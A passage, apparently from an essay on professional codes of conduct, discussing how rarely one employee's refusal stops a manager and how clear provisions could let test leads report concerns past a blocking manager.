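With p at 20 per cent, the manager succeeds 89 per cent of the time, even though four in five people would refuse. If a clear provision lowers p to 5 per cent, the manager's success rate falls to 40 per cent, and at 1 per cent it is about 10 per cent. In practice the decisions would not be independent, since people who hear that a colleague refused may find it easier to refuse too. The calculation still shows why one person's refusal achieves so little when a code is loose enough for even a few colleagues to read it differently.

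The best wording would also permit the practitioner to act, as the firm's own version of provision 2.5 does for a test lead whose manager blocks the report. A company that appoints an outside evaluator could list in advance what its staff may share, which channels they may use, and who will decide within a day if they are unsure. Such a list might prevent a dispute like the one at OpenAI, or at least make it easier to tell who broke which rule.

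ACM cannot impose a provision like this on an employer, and employees who have it may not use it. In the experiment by Ford and others, even a promise of amnesty made hardly any difference. The evidence on enforced codes suggests that people also look at what happens to those who use or break a rule. A test lead who has seen the firm support a colleague who went over a manager's head will probably trust the provision more than one who has only read it.
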